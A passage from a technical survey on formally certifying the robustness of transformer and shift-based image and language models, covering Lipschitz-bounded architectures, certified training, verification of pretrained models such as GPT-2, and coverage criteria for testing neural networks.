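In next-character prediction, Kim and colleagues found that switching to distances barely affected performance and sharing the matrix reduced it slightly. They then divided each attention block by its Lipschitz bound, so that its constant was at most 1. With two layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss rose from 1.06 for the ordinary transformer to 1.25. Adding layers reversed most of this increase. The constrained model reached 1.03 with 16 layers, while the ordinary one reached 1.02 with eight and failed to train beyond ten.

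*LipsFormer* uses the cosine of the angle between query and key, which lies between −1 and 1 however long the vectors are. This makes attention Lipschitz without a shared matrix, provided that the weights have bounded norms and a small constant prevents division by zero.

### Shrinking a pretrained transformer

In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) tried to reduce the constants of pretrained transformers. They replaced dot-product attention with the distance version and retrained it with the other layers frozen. Then, layer by layer, they alternated between shrinking all the weights slightly and correcting them so that the layer's outputs stayed close to the originals. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network.

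On a six-layer CIFAR-10 transformer, this lowered the bound on L from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1, and accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.1%. Certified accuracy was 33.1% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (0.14), the usual radius in this line of research. If every pixel value changes equally, that radius allows each one to change by about two thirds of a brightness step.

The method mostly failed on larger models. Of 14 transformers pretrained on ImageNet, 12 had a certified accuracy of zero. For the base-size vision transformer, the bound fell from about 10²⁹ to 1,720, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But even with the lower bound, a certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of about 340, and no image had one that large. An attack at the same radius left 59.3% of a sample of images correctly classified, so the bound was probably very loose. The two models with nonzero certified accuracy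 were the smallest, at about five million parameters each, with certified accuracies of 21.7% and 17.3%.

### Replacing attention with shifts

Information can move between patches without attention. ShiftViT, a network from 2022, shifts some of each token's numbers to the neighbouring patches. This step has no trained weights, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 because moving numbers around cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

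In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) made the rest of ShiftViT easier to bound. Among other changes, they replaced GELU, whose Lipschitz constant is about 1.13, with an activation that sorts pairs of numbers and has a constant of 1. A factor of 1.13 per layer compounds to about 4.3 over 12 layers. They also replaced the feed-forward block with a convolution that allows a tighter bound, and started training from orthogonal matrices.

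On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT had a clean accuracy of 71.8% and a reported certified accuracy of 63.2% at 36/255. Its L was 192, much higher than CertViT's 9.1, but its margins were large enough to make up for this. The comparison with CertViT does not isolate the effect of removing attention, because LipShiFT has 49 million parameters and CertViT's CIFAR-10 model has four million. Menon and colleagues list CertViT's models at ten times their real size, which hides this difference in size.

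The certified figures also depend on an unproved step. Menon and colleagues multiply their bound on L by one minus the rate of dropout, a training technique that sets random values to zero. In PyTorch, which they used, dropout does nothing after training, so it cannot lower L. At a rate of 0.6, the highest they tried, this factor makes every radius 2.5 times as large as the original bound justifies. They report that this rate gave the highest certified accuracy and attribute the result to the factor. A strong attack left 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, so the true robust share could still be close to 63.2%, but the certificates do not prove it.

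Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, went further and designed every step to have a constant of at most 1. LipNeXt uses neither attention nor convolution. Each block does the following:

1. It adds a trained position embedding.
2. It multiplies each token by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the resulting numbers to neighbouring patches, and reverses the multiplication.
3. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a constant, and replaces some of the entries with their absolute values.

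Hu and colleagues chose shifts because of their proof that a convolution acting on one channel, with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

Keeping very large matrices orthogonal during training had been the main obstacle to scaling. An ordinary update breaks orthogonality, and earlier methods needed a lot of computation to restore it. LipNeXt's training instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, approximated by a few terms of a power series, and removes the accumulated error after every pass through the data. The certificate depends on this correction because if each of the 96 matrix multiplications in a 32-block network stretched distances by 0.1%, L would be 1.10 instead of 1.

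The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for models trained without artificially generated images. BRONet is a convolutional network from 2025 with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Network | How patches exchange information | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Distance-based attention | 4 million | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 49 million | 71.8% | 63.2% (unproved) |
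| BRONet | Convolution | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |

At similar sizes, shifts and convolution do about equally well. LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters and generated training images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy.

The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, had a clean accuracy of 57.0% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and uses generated images, had a certified accuracy of 40.7%, so the much larger network gains little at this radius. At a radius of 1, a second LipNeXt of the same size had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an older convolutional network with 51 million parameters. The smoothed transformer described earlier reached 54.3% at that radius, but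 its guarantee is only statistical.

Larger versions of LipNeXt might narrow that gap. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks added nothing.

### Dividing by a number that depends on the image

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a token's entries and divides by

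√(σ² + η),

where σ² is their variance and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If η is one millionth and the entries are almost equal, the divisor is close to 0.001, so small differences can grow a thousandfold. The token (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), but (0.501, 0.499) becomes (0.71, −0.71).

Kim and colleagues prove that layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant, but each use of it can multiply the bound for the whole network by up to 1,000, which makes that bound too loose to be useful. The large factor comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which also loosens the bounds in bound propagation, as explained in the first section.

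LipShiFT therefore uses CenterNorm, from *LipsFormer*. CenterNorm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so only its trained scale can increase the distance between two inputs. The loss of accuracy can be small, as it was when Shi and colleagues removed the division from their text classifiers.

Batch normalisation also divides, but after training the divisor no longer depends on the image. The layer estimates each channel's mean and variance from many training images, then keeps them fixed. At test time it multiplies and shifts each channel by constants, and a verifier can merge this operation into a neighbouring linear layer without losing precision. Both vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition use batch normalisation.

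According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers also kept these networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. The networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 60%, while Gupta and Verma's six-layer transformer reached 81.4% before they constrained it. The roughly 20-point difference is not due to batch normalisation alone, since the competition networks are also much smaller and trained mainly on attacked images, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

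### Replacing softmax

Sparsemax made it possible to encode a small transformer exactly, as described earlier, but that model's lane departure task was too small to show how much sparsemax would hurt performance on images.

A simpler alternative is ReLU attention. One version sets each weight to max(0, score) divided by the number of tokens. Without softmax's shared denominator, each weight depends on only one score, so the verifier can use its ordinary ReLU rules. But the weights no longer add up to one, so the output is not an average of the values and can grow with the scores.

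Replacing softmax with sparsemax or ReLU does not give attention a finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. In the three-token example with m = 100, the output rises at a rate of 6,667 with softmax, about 20,000 with sparsemax and 3,333 with ReLU attention. Sparsemax does worse than softmax because its own Lipschitz constant is 1 instead of 1/2. These replacements can help a verifier that splits cases, since the attention weights are simpler within each case, but the verifier must still handle the products of queries and keys. A Lipschitz certificate requires changing how the scores are computed, for example by using distances or cosines instead of dot products.

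### Training on the bounds

A network that is easy to bound can still have margins too small for certification. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training objective.

Training with interval bounds passes a whole perturbation set through the network as intervals at each step. The step then takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and trains the network as if those were its real outputs. In the toy network from the first section, the score for the correct class, A, ranges from 1.0 to 1.6 and the score for B from 0.5 to 1.2, so the step uses 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B and treats the image as misclassified.

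Training might reduce the weight of a₂ in B from 2 to 0.5. The highest B then falls to 0.9, and intervals alone prove the property. The scores on the unchanged image stay the same because a₂ is zero there. But certified training loses accuracy through changes like this, because the network now makes less use of a₂, which might have helped to classify other images.

The loss in clean accuracy grows with ε. Kaulen's standard-width network for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 83.5% when trained for ε = 2/255. The same architecture trained for ε = 8/255 reached only 57.2%, with a certified accuracy of 35.5%. α,β-CROWN left 1.3% of images undecided on the second network, about a fifth as many as on the first, so training for the larger ε also made verification easier.

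Interval training is harder to use on transformers because interval bounds loosen so quickly from layer to layer that the training objective would mostly measure their looseness. The competition's three-layer vision transformer was trained with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval term. It is more accurate than the two-layer network, which had no interval term, but the two also differ in depth, patch size and training ε, so the comparison does not show what effect the interval term had.

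Training with Lipschitz bounds works similarly. A 2018 method that Gupta and Verma describe adds √2·ε·L to the score of every wrong class during training, so the correct class has to outscore the others by the margin that a certificate requires. LipShiFT and LipNeXt use a later version of this idea called EMMA, which adjusts the radius during training so that the network does not have to meet the full requirement from the start.

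### Variation between random seeds

The random seed that sets a network's initial weights can greatly affect its certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks, differing only in the seed, to classify handwritten digits. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN on each network with the same 100 test images and a limit of five minutes per image.

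At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks and a gap of 83 points between the networks with the highest and lowest certified shares. Accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On a second task, finding frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

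Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers, including *LipNeXt*, that report improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, so they argue that many of the reported gains could be due to luck.

The comparison is probably too harsh. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, with no incentive to keep margins large, and the variation was greatest at values of ε where about half the proofs succeeded. Networks trained for certification may vary less. The five-minute limit may also have added to the spread, because networks that were slow to verify counted as less robust. None of the networks was a transformer. Still, given the study's findings, a result from a single training run is hard to interpret, and certified training of a two-billion-parameter network is expensive to repeat.

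A certificate applies to one set of weights, so a manufacturer could train ten networks with different random seeds and deploy the best. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune and that the best network's advantage may not carry over to new images. To check, they split the 100 images in half. On digits, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966 at every ε. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. Choosing the best seed is reasonable if engineers choose it on one set of images and report certified accuracy on another, but the second figure may be lower than the first.

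### Whether the result is still a transformer

Menon and colleagues call LipShiFT transformer-based, and it keeps the general layout of a vision transformer. LipNeXt also keeps the division into patches, the position embeddings and the stack of identical blocks. Some researchers think this layout contributes more to transformers' success than attention does, and LipNeXt's results fit that view.

But neither network computes its mixing weights from the image, which is the feature that made transformers hard to verify. A shift moves the same channels between the same patches for every image. Information travels one patch per block, whereas attention can connect opposite corners of an image in a single layer. A shift network also needs a complete grid of patches, so it can't drop the tokens under a sticker as the masking methods do.

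Someone who needs a certified classifier and can train it from scratch need not care whether it is called a transformer. But results from shift networks provide little evidence about whether the attention layers of an existing vision transformer can be certified. CertViT keeps a form of attention, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than half that of LipNeXt, though its model is also much smaller.

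### The case against a global limit

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi et al., 2026) argues that global Lipschitz limits do not suit transformers. The paper is about language models, and one of its objections is that distances between word vectors do not correspond to differences between texts. This matters less for images, because a small distance between two images means that their pixels are similar. Two other objections do apply to vision: bounds become looser with every layer, and limiting the Lipschitz constant forces attention to spread its weight across many tokens when the task requires it to pick out one. The paper cites earlier work for these claims but does not test them.

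Simple arithmetic supports the point about spreading. If scores are plain cosines between −1 and 1, the most weight that one of 197 tokens can receive is

e / (e + 196/e) = 3.6%.

Multiplying the cosines by 5 raises this to 99%, but it also makes the scores change five times as fast when the input changes. It is therefore difficult to have both sharp attention and a small constant.

The limit restricts how quickly attention can switch from one token to another, but it still allows sharp attention on any particular image. If a head has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the values of two tokens are a distance of 2 apart, the head can give 99% of its weight to the first token on one input and 99% to the second on another, as long as those inputs are at least 1.96 apart. Some such restriction is unavoidable whatever the architecture, because two images whose certified balls overlap must get the same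 answer. Applying the limit to every layer restricts the network further, because it prevents the network from amplifying a difference in one layer and reducing it again in a later one.

The experiments give some support to each side. Kim and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by adding layers, but their task, predicting the next character, may not need very sharp attention. LipNeXt improved as it grew wider, but it has no attention to constrain. Its 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet is also far below the 78.8% that Gupta and Verma report for an ordinary base-size vision transformer, which is about 25 times smaller. In return, LipNeXt offers certificates at a radius of 36/255, which, spread evenly over a 224-pixel image, allows each pixel value to change by less than a tenth of a brightness step. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' complaint that Lipschitz training gives up accuracy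 for very small certified radii.

A local limit, which has to hold only near one image, might avoid part of the conflict. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 bound on attention that includes the sensitivity of softmax at its current weights. With two tokens, this sensitivity is 0.5 when the weights are equal and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Attention is therefore more stable when one token has nearly all the weight, and a local bound can be smaller near such inputs. A global bound can't be, because it also has to cover the inputs at which attention switches between tokens. But a certificate needs the local bound to hold throughout the perturbation set, so the verifier would have to bound the attention weights again for every image. Computing the certificate would then take more than one run and a division.

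## From small test networks to pretrained models

Most transformers in use today are large pretrained models that their owners cannot rebuild for certification. LipNeXt has two billion parameters, but its designers chose every layer so that they could certify it. Randomized smoothing works with an unmodified vision transformer of 305 million parameters, but its certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of the input. The most ambitious results for pretrained transformers that run once on their input come from language models, where "certified" has several meanings.

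### One linear approximation for the whole network

Zhang and colleagues tested two pretrained models from input to output. They used BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters in two layers, to label film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. For both models, the perturbation set lets every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε.

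A zonotope carried through 12 layers would collect far too many noise terms. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the whole network as one function f and approximate it once, around the unchanged input x:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ + remainder.

J, the Jacobian, contains the slope of each output with respect to each input number. One backward pass, the operation used in training, gives all the slopes for one output. The linear part can change that output by at most ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The remainder is at most

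ε · max ‖∇f(z) − ∇f(x)‖₁, over all z in the perturbation set,

where ∇f(z) is the list of slopes at z. In other words, the remainder is small if the slopes barely change within the set.

Suppose the margin depends on a single number t between −1 and 1. At t = 0 the margin is 0.5 and its slope is 0.2, so the linear part can lower the margin by at most 0.2. If the slope always stays within 0.1 of that value, the nonlinear part can lower it by at most another 0.1. The margin is then at least 0.2 for every t in the range, which proves robustness.

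GPT-2 has too many possible output tokens to run a backward pass for each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute slopes only for the 20 highest-scoring tokens and use a cruder bound for the rest. The cruder bound relies on each token's score being the dot product of a fixed vector and the network's final hidden vector, so the score can change by at most the length of the fixed vector times the distance the hidden vector moves. The method certifies a prediction if the top token's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other token.

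The table shows the results for 100 film reviews and 50 GPT-2 inputs, next to the share on which an attack failed:

| ε | BERT-tiny: certified | BERT-tiny: attack failed | GPT-2: certified | GPT-2: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 40% | 90% |

BERT-tiny took 0.7 seconds per review and GPT-2 took about 22 seconds per input. BERT-tiny classified all 100 test reviews correctly but only 71.1% of the full validation set, so its figures are not certified accuracies. If the 95% rate held for every correctly classified review, certified accuracy would be about 68%.

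GPT-2's fall to 40% comes mostly from the crude bound on the 50,237 tokens outside the top 20. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 45 of the 50 predictions would pass if they were compared only with the top 20 tokens.

### Whether this is a proof

The remainder formula requires the largest change in slope anywhere in the perturbation set, which nobody can compute tightly for a transformer. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it by measuring the slopes at 30 points, taking the largest change, adding an allowance for variation between the points, and multiplying by a safety factor. They use the same method with 20 points to estimate how far GPT-2's hidden vector moves.

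This invalidates the argument in the one-number example. Suppose 0.1 is only the largest change in slope among 30 random points. Doubling it for safety still leaves a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, so the method certifies the input. But the slope could be 50 on a stretch between −1 and 0 that covers 1% of the range. The margin would drop by 1 across that stretch and become negative, and all 30 random points would miss the stretch 74% of the time. An eight-token input to GPT-2 has 6,144 numbers instead of one, which leaves far more room for such a region.

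With the original safety factor of 1.5, the method certified two GPT-2 predictions that an attack then changed. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.0, which removed both errors but lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They report no false certificates in 450 tests, but the tests used only 150 inputs, each at three values of ε, and they had already used the GPT-2 inputs to choose the factor. Even with fresh inputs and a perfect attack, finding no errors among 49 certificates would still be compatible with a false-certificate rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

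Zhang and colleagues' argument that the method stays sound fails because their estimate of the remainder may be below the true value. They point out that a fully proved upper bound on the remainder is always larger than the estimate, but this does not show that the estimate is large enough. On a four-layer toy transformer, the proved bound reached 249, while the estimate, including its safety factor, was 0.22. A verifier that used the proved bound would be sound but would probably certify nothing.

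Smoothing also relies on samples, but it uses them to estimate how often the model predicts a class, and statistics can bound the error of that estimate. They can't bound the error of a sampled maximum in the same way, because a single unsampled point can exceed all the sampled ones. The BERT-tiny and GPT-2 results are therefore estimates of robustness that have held up against some attacks, not proofs or guarantees with a stated error probability.

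Other results in the same paper are harder to explain, because the method certified more cases than survived a search for counterexamples. On the fourth layer of the toy transformer, it certified that the most-attended token stays the same in 85% of 40 cases, but only 80% survived the search. In GPT-2's first layer, where the method needs no sampled remainder, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a head keeps at least a fifth of its attention on its main token. At ε = 0.005, they certified 85.4% of 480 cases, but only 44.8% survived. Unless the two figures measure different things, at least 195 of those certificates are false. The paper presents the higher figure as an advantage of the method.

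### A perturbation set with one sentence in it

Even a sound certificate at these values of ε would cover only one real text, the review itself. The two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary are 0.030 apart in the maximum norm, 15 times the largest ε in the table above, so the perturbation set around a review contains no other review of the same length. One ordinary run of the model would check that review, so the certificate matters only against someone who can alter the embeddings directly.

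Changing actual words has a much larger effect. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that replacing a single word with a listed synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

This problem is less severe for images, because even the ε = 1/255 ball around the stop sign photograph contains an enormous number of images that a camera could record.

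### Checking one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff also ran a verifier on parts of larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 2B, to check the tools researchers use to interpret such models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of features with readable labels, then reconstructs the activations from those features. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward block in a similar way. If either tool's output differs much from what it is meant to reproduce, its features may mislead a safety auditor.

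For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on paraphrases and recorded the range of every activation at one layer. These ranges define a box, and they used zonotopes to bound the largest difference between the stand-in and the original anywhere inside it. At layer 1 of Llama, with one word changed, the median worst difference was between 0.055, a lower bound from an attack, and 0.225, an upper bound from the proof. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, the bounds were 0.187 and 1.935.

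These proofs involve much less of the models than the parameter counts suggest. The appendix results for Llama, Gemma and a distilled Qwen model compare an autoencoder's output with its own input, so the proofs use none of the language models' weights. The transcoder proofs for GPT-2 include one of the model's feed-forward blocks, but none of the proofs includes attention. The boxes come from sampled paraphrases, so another allowed paraphrase could produce activations outside them.

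Ladner and Althoff propose to verify a whole model by linking proofs for its blocks. Each proof would bound a block's outputs for a box of inputs, and those outputs would have to fit inside the next block's box. If the first proof bounds the outputs between −2 and 2 but the second covers only inputs between −1 and 1, the proofs can't be linked. Someone must then tighten the first bound, enlarge the second box or retrain the model.

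At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them is difficult because the bounds grow much faster than the boxes. When Ladner and Althoff increased the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 for the standard autoencoder at that layer, the median proved difference rose from 320 to 51,200. Training on the reachable sets lowered the median at radius 0.5 to about 18,000, which is still far too large to be useful.

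### Leaving the encoder out

Another approach leaves the pretrained model unverified and proves a property only of the classifier that follows it. As Casadio notes, formal verification of neural networks started in computer vision, and this approach lets researchers apply the same tools to language classifiers. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, the pretrained transformer Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a two-layer network classifies the embedding. The verifier receives only the two-layer network and a set of embeddings, so the size of Sentence-BERT does not affect how hard the proof is.

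Suppose a medical chatbot uses such a classifier to recognize emergencies. "My chest hurts" has the embedding (0.2, 0.5), and a verifier proves that the classifier answers "emergency" whenever each number changes by at most 0.1. A patient types "my chset hurts," and the encoder produces (0.45, 0.5). The first number has changed by 0.25, which is more than the proof covers, so the chatbot may miss the emergency even though the proof is correct. Engineers can encode thousands of misspellings and count how many stay within the proven range, but this only tests the encoder, and a misspelling they didn't try may fall outside that range.

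Vision-language models allow a similar shortcut. They encode images and text as unit vectors in the same space and give an image the class whose text vector is most similar to it. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use two prompts to describe a change, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza." The two text vectors span a plane. The method rotates the part of the image vector that lies in the plane and keeps the rest fixed:

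z(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, r is the length of the part inside it, and z⊥ is the part outside. The difference between two class scores then has the form

a cos φ + b sin φ + c,

and a computer can solve exactly for the angles at which it is zero. Between those angles the answer cannot change. Nothing needs a relaxation, because the calculation starts after the encoder. For one photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, the prediction stayed the same until the rotation was 77% complete, then changed to samosa.

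An example with three coordinates shows what this certificate can miss. Let e₁ and e₂ be the first two axes, and let e₂ represent fog. The text vector for "stop sign" is (1, 0, 0), and the one for "speed limit" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A clear photograph of a stop sign has the image vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), so "stop sign" scores 0.8 and "speed limit" scores 0.48. If the image vector is rotated from e₁ toward e₂, "stop sign" keeps the higher score up to 28°, and the method certifies that range.

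Real fog then produces the image vector (0.6, 0.1, 0.79). Its angle in the plane is only 9.5°, well within the certified range, but the third coordinate has grown from 0.6 to 0.79. "Speed limit" now scores higher, 0.69 to 0.6. The certificate covers only one arc through the embedding space, and the foggy image's vector is not on that arc. A sticker or a small change to the pixels could also move the vector off it.

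Yang and colleagues report that their transformations match the intended changes on generated and real images, so the certificates may help engineers find which descriptions confuse a model. But the match with real photographs is only approximate. For the triangular gyoza, the nearest image in the dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the rotated vector, an angle of about 23°.

### Turning attention into an automaton

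Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a simpler model that existing algorithms can check. They begin with a decoder, which reads text from left to right, and give it a single attention layer. For the last token's query q, attention computes

Σ vⱼ exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ).

A recurrent network can read the tokens one at a time, keep a running total for each sum and divide at the end. The published version needs a small fix because its update already keeps the average and its output step divides again. The network also has to know the last token's query before it starts. With one layer and no position information, it could get around this by keeping separate totals for every possible last token. In a second layer, the query depends on all the preceding text, so there are too many possible queries to keep totals for each.

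The next step is to approximate the recurrent network by a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a matrix of weights for each symbol. The number of states needed to reproduce the network exactly equals the rank of a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the beginning and ending joined together. For example, if each extra symbol halves the output, every row is a multiple of the first, so one state is enough. Using fewer states gives an approximation, and any property proved for the automaton then holds for the transformer only up to the approximation error.

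The table grows exponentially with string length. With two symbols and beginnings and endings of up to ten symbols, it has about 4 million entries. With GPT-2's vocabulary and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸. Images would need a far larger table, because a single 16×16-pixel colour patch can take 256⁷⁶⁸ values. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

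### What limits the size

Memory is an early obstacle to verifying vision transformers with zonotopes. To cover a ball of pixel perturbations around a 224×224 color image, a zonotope must store how each number in a layer depends on 150,528 pixel values. The tokens of the smallest standard vision transformer contain 151,296 numbers, so the coefficients for one layer take about 91 gigabytes, compared with 0.34 gigabytes for all the model's weights. Nonlinear steps then add more noise terms, which take more memory.

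Verifiers can save memory by merging terms, but this loosens the bounds. For GPT-2's second layer, Zhang and colleagues kept 128 of the 6,144 columns of slopes. They certified that the most-attended token would stay the same in 47.9% of cases, while the attack failed to change it in 78.1%. They attribute most of this gap to the discarded columns.

The structure of a network sometimes makes it possible to save memory without adding approximation error. The Llama autoencoder has 131,072 features, and storing its zonotope would take about 70 gigabytes. Because the autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer between two linear maps, Ladner and Althoff could combine the matrices and reduce this to about one gigabyte, which fits on a laptop. The same method does not work for a full transformer because it has too many nonlinear steps between its linear maps.

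Methods that bound every step fail in deeper networks because the error in their bounds accumulates. When Zhang and colleagues propagated zonotopes through their four-layer toy transformer at ε = 0.005, they certified the most-attended token in 12.5% of cases at the third layer and none at the fourth. On GPT-2 at ε = 0.001, the same approach certified none by the second layer. The single linear approximation avoids this accumulation, but its remainder is estimated from samples rather than proved.

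Longer inputs add to both problems. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the effect on a GRU, a recurrent network, by changing one token and computing zonotope bounds for the final output. Computing the bounds took 0.09 seconds when the changed token was 16 steps from the end, 0.95 seconds at 128 steps and 8.3 seconds at 1,024, roughly in proportion to the distance. A transformer also compares every pair of tokens, and the 197 tokens of a standard vision transformer form about 600 times as many pairs as the eight tokens in the BERT-tiny tests.

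Discrete inputs are mainly a problem for text. If each of 20 words has five acceptable alternatives, there are 95 trillion sentences to check. Verifiers therefore enclose the alternatives in a continuous set, such as the boxes of Ladner and Althoff or the zonotopes in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a framework for fairness certificates. Such a set must contain the embeddings of all the alternatives, so it also includes points between them that match no word. A proof can fail because of those points even if the model handles every real sentence correctly.

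## Coverage criteria: how much testing is enough

Verifiers cannot yet prove much about a full-size vision transformer, so engineers who deploy one will rely mainly on tests and need a rule for when to stop testing. A coverage criterion measures how much of a model's internal behaviour or input domain a test suite has exercised. Unlike a certificate, which rules out every failure in a perturbation set, full coverage does not rule out failures on untested images.

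Coverage began with ordinary software, where the simplest version is the share of program lines that at least one test runs. At the strictest level of aviation software, developers have to meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a cockpit alarm should sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, or if the pilot presses a test button. Four tests are enough:

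| Test | Gear up | Aircraft low | Button pressed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | on |
| 2 | no | yes | no | off |
| 3 | yes | no | no | off |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the altitude, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. The alarm changes within each pair. If the programmer forgot the altitude condition, the alarm would sound in test 3 and reveal the mistake. Tests 1 and 2 alone would miss it, even though they produce both outcomes.

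A neural network's code contains few decisions of this kind. It performs the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph runs nearly every line. Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines in *DeepXplore* (2017). *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers that followed. Engineers use coverage to judge a test suite, steer programs that generate new tests, and choose which tests to label by hand.

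### A layer of four neurons

Take four neurons whose values before ReLU ranged from −2 to 2 on the training images, and a suite of three tests:

| Neuron | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| n₂ | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| n₃ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| n₄ | −1.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose value exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

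NC = (neurons with a value above t on some test) / (all neurons).

With t = 0, every neuron except n₄ counts as covered, so coverage is 75%. With t = 1, it is 50%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares this criterion to statement coverage in software, since a neuron needs only one activation to count as covered.

k-multisection coverage is finer. It divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

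KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons).

With k = 4, each section is 1 wide. The tests reach one section of n₁, two of n₂, one of n₃ and two of n₄, for a total of 6 of 16 sections (37.5%). The value 2.5 doesn't count because it lies outside the training range.

Boundary coverage counts those outside values. Each of the four neurons has one target below its range and one above it, and the suite hits one of these eight targets (12.5%). Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the targets above the range, and the suite hits one of those four (25%). Top-k coverage counts the neurons that rank among the k highest in their layer on at least one test. For k = 1, these are n₁ and n₃ (50%). The same three tests score from 12.5% to 75% depending on the criterion and its settings, so a coverage figure means little unless both are reported with it.

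In 2018, Youcheng Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks. In their sign-sign criterion, the condition is the sign of one neuron and the decision is the sign of a neuron m in the next layer. Two tests cover the pair if the first neuron and m both change sign while the other neurons in the first neuron's layer keep theirs. For example, let m = a₁ − 3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the ReLU outputs of n₁ and n₂. Between tests 1 and 2, n₂ is the only neuron in its layer that changes sign, and m goes from 1.5 to −0.7, so the tests cover the pair (n₂, m).

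The analogy with software is imperfect because a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes, whereas holding the gear and the button fixed holds everything else fixed. If m were a₁ − 3a₂ − 1.2, it would go from 0.3 to −1.9 and the pair would still count as covered, even though the fall of n₁ from 1.5 to 1.1 is enough to make m negative without any change in n₂.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) built a tool that computes all these criteria, described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. They tried it on small image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft along taxiways.

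Surprise measures, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, compare each test with the training data. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a lists the neuron values on the test, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance over the training images. If the four neurons had mean 0 and variance 1 in training and did not vary together, this would be the ordinary length of the column. The three tests would have surprises of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.1. Surprise coverage divides a range of surprise, say 0 to 4, into sections and counts those the tests reach. With sections of width 1, that is two of four.

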